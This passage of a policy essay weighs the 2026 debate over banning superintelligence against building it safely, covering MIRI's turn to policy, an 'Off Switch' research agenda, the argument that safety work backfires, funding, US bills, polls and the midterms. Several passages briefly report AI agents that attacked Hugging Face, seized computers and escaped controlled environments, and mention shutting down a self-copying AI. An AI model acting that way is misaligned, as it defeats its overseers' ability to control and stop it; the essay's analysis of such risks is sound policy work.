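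Capability evaluation is useful under either goal. A company that wants to build safely can use the results to decide whether to build its next model, and a government that can halt development can use them to decide when to do so. Barnett and Scher point out that false alarms could be harmful and that a halt called too late would be useless, so evaluators have to predict what models will be able to do months ahead.

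Security research also serves both goals, up to a point. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, gets the model's abilities without the training that inspectors might have noticed. According to Barnett and Scher, AI companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state. But they also ask whether security could be too good, since states that can't see into each other's projects can't tell whether those projects have stopped. A company trying to build superintelligence first has much less reason to worry about being unable to check.

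Some alignment techniques would help enforce a ban. Developers already train models to refuse certain requests, and can try to remove specific knowledge from them. Barnett and Scher suggest using both methods to make existing models worse at helping people build dangerous ones. They would also use AI control, the study of how to get safe work out of an AI that might be misaligned, to decide which systems people could keep running during a halt.

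### MIRI's move from alignment to policy

MIRI has changed its research more than once. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in a strategy update (MIRI 2024) that the founders set out in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In December 2020 Soares wrote that its latest research push had "largely failed". MIRI describes that push, which began in 2017, as heavy on engineering, although Belrose treats the result as a failure of theory.

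In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main work. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, its researchers' median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. It had also gained some hope that governments would act. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Prominent AI scientists began to publicly warn of extinction, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was.

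MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls the new hope only relative. The strategy update says that policy work is very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knows of looks worse. In its December end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

MIRI changed its work but not its final goal. In a footnote to the strategy update, MIRI says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. The halt it wants is therefore conditional, but it admits that regulators may find it hard to tell when the condition has been met. As a remedy, Soares suggests working on enhancing human intelligence or simulating human brains, partly because officials could recognise success there more easily. He and Yudkowsky think that people at their current ability shouldn't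 attempt technical alignment at all.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart argued in another footnote that MIRI could contribute most over the longer term through research, and that it should develop safety standards and measurements for regulators to use. She thought government advisers and company leaders needed rigorous technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. She also expected influencing companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

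A commenter on the strategy update questioned the pessimism about alignment. By the commenter's count, only ten to 20 people had tried original lines of attack, and many of them shared the same assumptions. A field can look stuck and then move quickly once somebody has the right concept. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This is a good argument against being certain that alignment won't be solved in time, but it gives no reason to expect that it will be. Someone answering for MIRI in the same discussion said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't assume that alignment wouldn't be solved in time, a concession that a supporter of a permanent ban would have no reason to make.

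Barnett and Scher's agenda is an example of research aimed at a halt. Most of its roughly 400 questions are about how to build and use what they call an Off Switch (the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI work worldwide). They divide a halt into an emergency response, a pause of months or years, and a moratorium that might last for centuries. For the emergency, they ask how to shut down an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers. For the pause, they ask whether the American lead is large enough for the United States to stop alone while it negotiates. For the moratorium, they ask how governments could centralise control of computing without becoming authoritarian.

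Barnett and Scher think that too few people have looked for ways to control AI other than through chips and security. One way could be to give AI experts other work. In 1994 several governments set up a centre in Moscow to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, and an AI treaty might need something similar for thousands of unemployed researchers. Although Barnett and Scher regard a halt as the only acceptable plan, they are preparing for the possibility that it won't happen. Their agenda therefore includes questions about plans they consider reckless, such as a race by the US government to build superintelligence. They ask which safety research such a project should have ready to give its AIs once the AIs are capable of doing it.

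### Whether alignment research backfires

Some people who want a ban fear that alignment research makes one less likely. They complain that it helps justify racing by making the danger look manageable, and that it makes weak systems good enough to sell. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about safety, including Amodei, helped develop it. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, whose success did much to start the present race. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a technical safety laboratory says that its own research could prove as transformative as RLHF,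 which may worry people who want a ban.

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, turn this kind of worry into a general argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so a friend should refuse it and let her break an ankle now instead of her neck later. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

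1. A safety failure will occur. (Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the world is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful when it comes.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to give up. They don't apply the argument to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help scalpels become more dangerous.

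An optimist can reject the first premise and say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because all safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and because safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helped equally with safety and with causing damage, a brief lapse would be enough for a disaster. An optimist can also challenge the second premise and say that people can limit the harm when safety fails. Cappelen and colleagues answer that repairing harm is usually harder than preventing it, though they admit that some measures could make a disaster both less likely and less severe.

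Another reply is that a severe first failure might teach people more than a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues, who use a climbing analogy, say that the same reasoning applies to the next climb, and the one after that. They find it naive to hope that a serious fall would end all climbing when a small one would not, but concede that they have no decisive argument against that hope.

The first premise also fails if AI development stops before any failure occurs, which is the purpose of a ban. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose AI advances through levels of capability, and each level carries a 50% chance of failure without safety work and a 10% chance with it. A failure at the first level does 1 unit of damage, and the damage doubles with each further level. Development ends at the first failure or when a ban takes effect, whichever comes first.

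| Ban takes effect after | Expected damage without safety work | Expected damage with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 levels | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 levels | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 levels | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 levels | 5.0 | 44.5 |

Safety work helps if a ban comes soon, because development will probably stop before anything goes wrong. As Cappelen and colleagues argue, it does harm if a ban comes late or never, so their argument should appeal most to people who have given up on a ban. But campaigners add that safety work itself delays the ban, and in this model a short delay is enough for the work to do harm. If the ban would come after five levels without safety work and after six with it, the work raises the expected damage from 2.5 to 4.1.

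The least realistic assumption is that the first failure ends development. The attack on Hugging Face was far too small to count as a failure in Cappelen and colleagues' sense, but it was a serious warning, and OpenAI restarted its large training run within weeks. If companies carry on after a small disaster, allowing one to happen early achieves very little. Cappelen and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if catastrophe is coming anyway, AI that seems safe might attract more investment and bring the catastrophe forward, which is also the campaigners' complaint. They give no evidence of how large this effect is. RLHF suggests that it can be real, though companies eager to sell chatbots would presumably have found another way to make them useful.

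Defenders of alignment research point out that somebody will need it if a ban fails. If a treaty collapsed, companies would resume racing with whatever alignment methods they had. Scher and colleagues also foresee a case in which leaders deliberately abandon the treaty. If leaders suspected that a secret project was close to superintelligence, they might have to weigh that danger against the danger of building it themselves. They would have better options, and choose better among them, if alignment researchers had kept working. This is a strong argument for anyone who thinks a ban might fail, and most supporters of a permanent ban should accept that it might.

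Defenders also say that safety research supplies the evidence that persuades governments. Barnett and Scher regard winning over decision makers as the hardest part of building an Off Switch. They want researchers to build harmless demonstrations of dangerous abilities and keep a database of misbehaviour by AI products, but warn that evidence that convinces some people doesn't convince others. Laboratory demonstrations may have helped so far, but they don't seem to have been decisive. MIRI attributes the change of mood in 2023 mainly to impressive new models and warnings by famous scientists, and Amodei cites a real attack among his reasons for wanting to slow down.

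A supporter of a ban might try to fund research that exposes faults while opposing research that repairs them. This is a sensible rough guide but hard to keep to, because any test that reveals a fault also gives developers a score to improve. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers worked from such scores.

### Who pays for what

Published funding figures suggest that most of the money goes to making AI safer and little to preventing superintelligence. The largest funder by far, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *Bulletin* lists 184 grants from its AI fund in 2025. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, reports that Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Not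 all of that is for alignment, since security serves every goal and fieldbuilding trains people who may later work on treaties.

Governments and companies pay for alignment research too. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million and made its first 60 grants. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing company, so businesses with a large stake in AI are helping to pay for independent safety research. Four Canadian projects in the scheme will receive up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). These sums exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

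Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for research on prohibitions. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* claims that stopping the race gets much less funding than the alternative, but gives no figures. A total for everything labelled AI policy wouldn't test that claim, because the author thinks much of that work does nothing about extinction. The author is also unsure why so little goes to stopping the race, and suggests that the main funder might oppose the idea or might have felt uncomfortable supporting something so far outside ordinary politics. The boundary between technical and policy work is also becoming less clear. FAR.AI is using its new money to grow from 15 technical researchers to more than 30, and is also starting a technical governance division.

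A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that people should choose their work more by what others neglect than by which outcome they expect. Even someone almost sure that a race would end in catastrophe should want a little safety research if nobody was doing any. Research on verification and treaties seems more neglected at present, so the argument favours it, but it would also support some alignment research if supporters of a ban ever controlled most of the money.

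## What each side asks of governments, and how it is received

Foundations and companies can pay for research, but only governments can order competitors to slow down or stop. By December 2026, both people who want to build superintelligence safely and people who want to prohibit it were asking governments to use that power. Their demands overlap more than their goals do. Some supporters of a permanent ban give reasons that would justify only a temporary one.

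### Slowing down in order to build

Employees of frontier AI companies made the most modest demand. In a July 2026 letter, they asked governments to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when anyone in a given country, or in the world, develops AI above a specified level of capability. The employees asked for the means to slow development, not for a slowdown. Someone who wants an extra year of safety research could sign this, and so could someone who wants development to stop for good but knows that inspectors can't yet enforce a halt.

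Amodei's demands have grown over the year. In June he wanted the government to go further than President Trump's executive order on AI and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, recommends that developers publish summaries of their tests, report regularly on their risks, and hire at least one independent evaluator. In September Amodei also called for evaluators embedded in each company, who would check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He cites as a precedent bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

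By November Amodei had sketched a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower frontier development overall. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't think obeying the law should protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of the essay, agrees on both points.

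Companies have a reason to want a law that binds their rivals too. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI as saying that without shared standards, more cautious developers would be at a competitive disadvantage. The day after they published this, Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, an Amazon model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download and modify. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

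Outsiders can't easily check that delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to begin. The blogger still believes something was postponed, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts if the company let them publish what they saw.

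Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, has the opposite complaint. He says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from newcomers. This is a serious objection to any licensing scheme and a stronger one to a permanent ban, because the officials enforcing a ban would have more power and keep it for longer.

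Trump prefers voluntary measures. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In June he set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but no court can enforce it.

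Several bills would go further than the accord without stopping development. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes the main ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain a way to shut them down, and would let three senior federal officials step in when a system was causing harm. The Stop Rogue AI Act, also bipartisan, would have a federal agency write standards for tracking AI agents and identifying who built and runs them. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, but the Senate blocked a bill from Republican Senator John Kennedy that would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown.

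Bill Gates thinks the debate about kill switches shows "how nontechnical various people are", because AI systems don't yet seize computers by themselves and resist attempts to shut them down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had arguably seized computers by themselves, although OpenAI was able to stop them. Gates prefers mandatory monitoring, which is close to what Amodei wants.

### Asking for a prohibition

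The Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) is still in committee in both chambers. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

The bill's initial pause would cover much more than superintelligence. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above the compute threshold, or deploy one they had not already released. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in the press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls.

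ControlAI, which lobbies legislators in Britain and Canada, asks politicians for less than its own plan, *A Narrow Path*, requires. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The statement they supported warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it calls for regulation rather than a prohibition. This makes it easier for cautious politicians to support, but the list of supporters doesn't show how many would vote for the plan's 20-year halt.

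| Demand | Would it bind companies? | Status in early December 2026 | Final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | No, it concerns tools for pacing | Published in July | Open |
| White House accord | No | Six companies have signed | Build |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Proposed, not law | Open |
| Amodei's five principles | Yes, if Congress turned them into law | An outline, which Anthropic follows in part | Build safely |
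| ControlAI's British statement | Yes, if Parliament acted on it | Over 100 parliamentarians support it | Open |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, with prison terms | In committee, with a new version due in January | Permanent ban |

Half of these demands do not specify a final goal, so the disagreement about it will not come up until somebody has to decide when the restrictions end.

### Who supports a ban, and who opposes it

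Axios describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. His allies on the right have agreed to less. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also campaigns against data centres, and he and Sanders both attended a conference on AI in September. Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but that doesn't commit him to a ban that would continue after a scientific consensus on safety.

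Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill itself. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His argument is that the risk is too high. It would no longer support a prohibition if researchers reduced the risk enough, so like Scholz's endorsement it fits a conditional ban at least as well as a permanent one. The endorsements are still good evidence that some people who know the technology well consider it dangerous, since they are asking Congress to outlaw what their employers are trying to build.

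Other safety campaigners have withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit" but that a "more measured approach" was needed. He wants an enforceable deal with China, and after the election he asked Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act and a law on reporting AI incidents. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. Such an agreement would be useful whichever goal governments eventually chose.

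Trump is the most powerful opponent. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams, and described efforts to control AI as a "globalist scheme". In November he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", as MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports. But he uses the term for AI in general and has told his administration to do the same in its documents, so he may have no settled view on whether anyone should build machines that outperform all humans. His usage still makes things harder for the sponsors, because a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI, including chatbots, to anyone who adopts it.

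Critics who call a ban futile usually mean that China would carry on. Casar says that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors respond that they would seek an agreement as well, and Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports negotiating, but Reagan did not dismantle American missiles until the Soviet Union had agreed to dismantle its own, whereas the bill would start the American pause without waiting for China. That would be risky unless Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress.

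People who call a ban dangerous often mean that a rival country would build superintelligence first. Trump says that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Jace Yarbrough, a newly elected Republican representative from Texas, wants to "beat China to the punch" on AI investment. This argument assumes that the winner could control its superintelligence. If it could not, the first country to build one would cause a catastrophe, whichever country it was.

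According to Axios, another group of critics regards talk of an apocalypse as hype for the industry and thinks society should deal with AI's effects on ordinary life. A company might well exaggerate the power of its product, but hype doesn't as easily explain why members of its safety staff would support a bill that threatened to dissolve their employer.

### What the polls measure

Sanders says that Congress should listen to the public, and he can cite several recent polls. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports an NBC exit poll, and *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) gives figures from Politico and Gallup. The table adds two earlier polls with questions directly about superhuman AI.

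| Pollster | Respondents and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | 60% would outlaw the development of smarter-than-human AI, and 87% would make developers prove that their systems are safe before release |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults, autumn 2025 | 64% want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or want none ever |
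| Alliance for Secure AI | American voters, just before the November 2026 election | 81% wanted candidates who support AI safety |
| NBC exit poll | American voters, November 2026 | Two thirds expect AI to do society more harm than good |
| Politico | Americans, reported in December 2026 | About two thirds see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
| Gallup | Americans, reported in December 2026 | 70% oppose AI data centres in their area |

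Campaigners for a prohibition quote the 64% figure most, but it includes both people who want superintelligence as soon as it is proven safe and people who never want it. Based on that figure alone, support for a permanent ban could be anywhere from zero to 64%. The figure is much better evidence that people oppose the status quo, since only 5% of the institute's respondents favoured fast development without regulation.

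The British question looks more like a test of support for a ban because it includes no condition, but it also specifies no duration. Since 60% of respondents supported the ban and 87% supported the law requiring proof of safety, at least 47% must have supported both. People can consistently want ordinary AI tested and smarter-than-human AI outlawed, but many of these respondents might also allow a smarter-than-human system that passed the tests. To find out, a pollster would have to ask whether people would allow superintelligence once most scientists agreed that it was safe.

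The later polls are even less specific. A candidate who "supports AI safety" could be Amodei's ally or Sanders's. Sanders also cites a finding that 81% of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. The number matches the Alliance's figure but comes from a different question, and it doesn't show what people want Congress to do. The Politico result is more striking, because most people evidently no longer regard extinction as science fiction. Still, someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction could hold any of the five positions in this debate except perhaps racing, and some people race because they think a rival would be more reckless.

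Opposition to data centres is even weaker evidence. In November voters approved 46 of 47 local measures to restrict them, by Giella's count. Sanders called this "an unmistakable message", but voters may also have objected to the electricity, water and land that data centres use. In a poll by the Associated Press and two research centres at the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Someone who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill might not mind researchers building superintelligence in another state.

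### What the midterms changed

Republican leaders could ignore the Sanders–Casar bill before the election, but from January Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes. The day after the election, Ansari, one of the bill's original House sponsors, wrote that a pause and a ban should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", and Casar reposted this with "Yes!" Even if no law passes, the new majorities can investigate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey predicted so many subpoenas that technology companies would need to plant new forests.

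Passing a ban is still unlikely. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so supporters would almost certainly need Republicans. Before the election, Trump threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote to override him, a permanent ban probably can't become federal law before his term ends in January 2029. On Kokotajlo's median forecast, AI companies will have automated their research by then.

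Milder bills have a better chance because they already have sponsors in both parties. In NBC's exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Giella suggests that Trump might have to reconsider his strategy on AI, one of the few subjects on which the parties can still work together. A Republican senator who would never vote to imprison AI developers might vote for a shutdown mechanism, particularly one like Kennedy's.

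The election was mostly a contest between stricter and lighter regulation, and prohibition was a marginal issue. Public First, a network that Amodei and Anthropic helped fund, spent over $63 million supporting candidates who favour stricter rules. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won (59%). Leading the Future, backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others in the technology industry, spent at least $54 million to promote light regulation, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (85%). These success rates are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats and spent far less on each. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. Neither network represented voters who want superintelligence never to exist.

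Political donations didn't reliably win agreement either. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, still called for federal guardrails. OpenAI's Brockman had given the network $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he withdrew after his employees protested the network's campaign against Alex Bores. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June.

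The new members' plans also resemble Amodei's more than Sanders's. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. Manny Rutinel, elected to the House from Colorado, wants developers to report serious incidents and have outsiders review major models before release. James Talarico, a new senator from Texas, emphasises keeping advanced chips away from foreign adversaries.

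### Whether a radical demand helps milder ones

Some campaigners hope a demand for a permanent ban will make a speed limit or a kill switch look moderate, while others fear it will discredit every proposal to restrain AI. Sociologists call a movement's more extreme groups its radical flank, and they have studied both possibilities in other movements.

The classic evidence comes from the American civil rights movement. Herbert Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) examined the income of the main organisations from 1957 to 1970. As some groups became more militant, outside donors gave much more money to the moderate ones. Haines concluded that the militants had contributed to this increase, presumably because wealthy donors and institutions preferred to strengthen groups they found more acceptable. But donors also had other reasons to give in the 1960s, including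 shock at the violence against peaceful protesters, so he could not isolate the militants' effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, whose tactics and aims varied in how radical they were. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and supported it more. Radical aims didn't have this effect.

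Sanders and Casar pursue a radical agenda using only conventional tactics: a bill, speeches and press calls. If the experimental result applies to AI policy, their demand for a permanent ban should do little to win public sympathy for Amodei's law. Stop AI, which practises civil disobedience, more closely resembles the groups that helped moderates in the experiments. There is similar evidence from a real campaign. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of more than a thousand British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. However, overall support for Friends of the Earth rose only from about 50% to 53%, and support for an organisation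 is not the same as support for a law.

A radical agenda may still work on politicians and journalists. Schifeling and Hoffman (2019), in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, studied the campaign to make universities sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The campaign made limited progress, but as it entered the news, previously marginal ideas in the American debate, such as a carbon tax, got more attention and came to seem more legitimate. This is probably the best precedent for the hope that calling for a ban will help milder rules, because the campaigners made a drastic demand by ordinary means. However, the study tracked public discussion rather than legislation, and the United States still has no federal carbon tax.

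The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. The White House accord came six days after Sanders introduced his bill, and a company that fears a ban has good reason to accept something weaker. But the Hugging Face attack had also frightened the industry, and the ten House members who wanted faster action cited AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments. Amodei was already asking for mandatory tests in June, almost three months before Sanders announced the ban. Steinhauser praised the sponsors and then asked for a more measured approach, which fits the idea that a radical flank helps, but he would probably have supported a kill switch anyway.

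There are also signs that calling for a ban harms milder proposals, or at least doesn't help them. Le Pogam described Amodei's speed limit as "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, although a much more drastic proposal was already before Congress. The Senate blocked Kennedy's shutdown bill in the same month that Sanders introduced the ban. When Trump promises not to rein in superintelligence, he doesn't distinguish between people who would stop AI and people who would inspect it. The call for a permanent ban makes it easy for opponents of inspections to claim that inspections are the first step toward prohibition. That claim would be partly true, since some supporters of a ban would welcome inspections as such a step.

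The older research is also limited because moderates and radicals in the civil rights movement broadly wanted to move in the same direction, whereas Amodei wants to build what Sanders wants to outlaw. The demand for a ban could therefore work as a radical flank, helping a more moderate proposal pass, without achieving a ban. If Congress, alarmed by the prospect of a ban, passed Amodei's speed limit instead, people who want safe superintelligence would count this as a success. But those who want a permanent ban would have helped create a system for approving ever more powerful AI, and might find that voters now considered the problem solved.

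It is also unclear how much the word "permanent" adds to these effects. Most of the objections to the Sanders–Casar bill, about China, innovation and the power of regulators, would also apply to a five-year moratorium. Opponents mainly dislike the idea of stopping, and few have attacked the absence of an exit condition, so dropping permanence would win over few of them. It might matter more to safety researchers and cautious companies, who could support a halt that ended when their work succeeded but have little to gain from a permanent one.

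## Whether the two goals call for the same actions now

Safety researchers who would accept a temporary halt have to decide whether to work with people who want a permanent one. Several replies to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* say they should. According to the commenter who divided Tegmark's Camp B in two, people who never want superintelligence and people who want it only when it is safe would recommend the same things for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan. The case for an alliance has three premises:

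- Both groups need a halt first, and without one it doesn't matter what they would do after it.
- Governments can repeal any ban, so accepting a permanent one now doesn't commit humanity forever.
- Extinction is an urgent threat, so arguments about stopping for five years, for 20 or for good can wait.

Another commenter pointed out that some people would most like superintelligence to arrive late and safely, but would still prefer a race with some effort at safety to never having it. Such people might refuse to support anything that would "tank the probability of ASI ever getting built". The commenter thought the two groups mostly agreed for now, and someone replied that they knew of no specific recommendation on which the groups differed.

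Even people with that ranking usually have reason to support a halt. Suppose someone values a safe superintelligence at 1, a race at 0.5 and never building at 0.2. If a halt has a chance e of becoming permanent and otherwise ends in a safe superintelligence, it is worth

(1 − e) × 1 + e × 0.2,

which is more than 0.5 as long as e is below 62.5%. Someone more optimistic about the race, who valued it at 0.8, would refuse once e passed 25%. Matthew Barnett's estimate in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 10% to 50% chance of restrictions with no fixed end, can't simply take the place of e. It includes the chance that nobody halts anything, and his "indefinite" need not mean forever. But he does think that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, while he is unsure about a brief one. People who agree with him should look closely at any feature of a halt that would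 make it hard to end.

### Five decisions

The table compares a builder, who wants superintelligence as soon as it seems safe enough, with supporters of a conditional and a permanent prohibition.

| Decision | Builder | Conditional prohibitionist | Permanent prohibitionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for a bill with no exit clause | Usually no | Yes, after trying to add one | Yes, and against adding one |
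| Take an alignment job at a frontier laboratory | Yes | Depends on the job | Usually no |
| Fund a joint international project to build superintelligence safely | Yes, if it would replace the race | Plan it now, build only when the condition is met | No |
| Dismantle chip factories instead of monitoring them | No | Only if monitoring fails | Yes, if other countries do the same |
| Let AI systems do alignment research during a halt | Yes | Only systems that people can control | No |

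The Sanders–Casar bill would impose a ban with no exit clause. A conditional prohibitionist has to compare that ban with what happens if the bill fails, which at present is that the race continues. Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed a ban only for the foreseeable future, also thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Anyone who believes that should vote for the bill, even if the ban might outlast its purpose.

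But legislators vote on amendments before they vote on the bill, and the allies would split over amendments. The early summary by Sanders and Casar doesn't assign anyone to report on whether the ban is still needed. A conditional prohibitionist could propose giving that task to the bill's advisory board of AI experts. A permanent prohibitionist would probably see such reports as a step toward repeal and vote against the amendment.

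Most builders would prefer a law like Amodei's. Some people who want safe superintelligence want a ban first, because they think an unsafe superintelligence is much easier to build and that anyone learning to build the safe kind would also learn to build the unsafe kind. They would still need an exemption for their own work, which this bill doesn't include.

An alignment job at a frontier laboratory suits a builder, since the laboratory has the most capable models to study. A conditional prohibitionist might accept the job if they could publish methods that certifiers would later use, but not if the work mainly made a product easier to sell. A permanent prohibitionist has little use for the research and may fear that it helps companies justify racing, but might still want allies inside these companies, such as Scholz and OpenAI's Cerón Uribe.

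How much such allies can do depends on whether they feel free to speak. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark invites nervous employees to promise to sign the Statement on Superintelligence if, say, five or ten colleagues also do. In the replies, the OpenAI employee who rejected the Statement encouraged colleagues who agreed with it to sign, and knew of nobody who had suffered for supporting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Someone answered that employees probably worry about how companies might treat them in future as well as now.

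Conditional and permanent prohibitionists disagree most clearly about the joint project. One version, a proposal called MAGIC, would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in a single multinational laboratory. Builders could support this if they cared more about ending the race than about their own company winning it. Conditional prohibitionists would see the laboratory as a possible way out of the ban, as long as it built nothing superhuman until their condition was met. It might also make the ban easier to keep, because governments that expect a share of the benefits have less reason to cheat. Permanent prohibitionists would consider the laboratory an officially approved violation of the ban. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, so the United States could hardly help fund such a laboratory.

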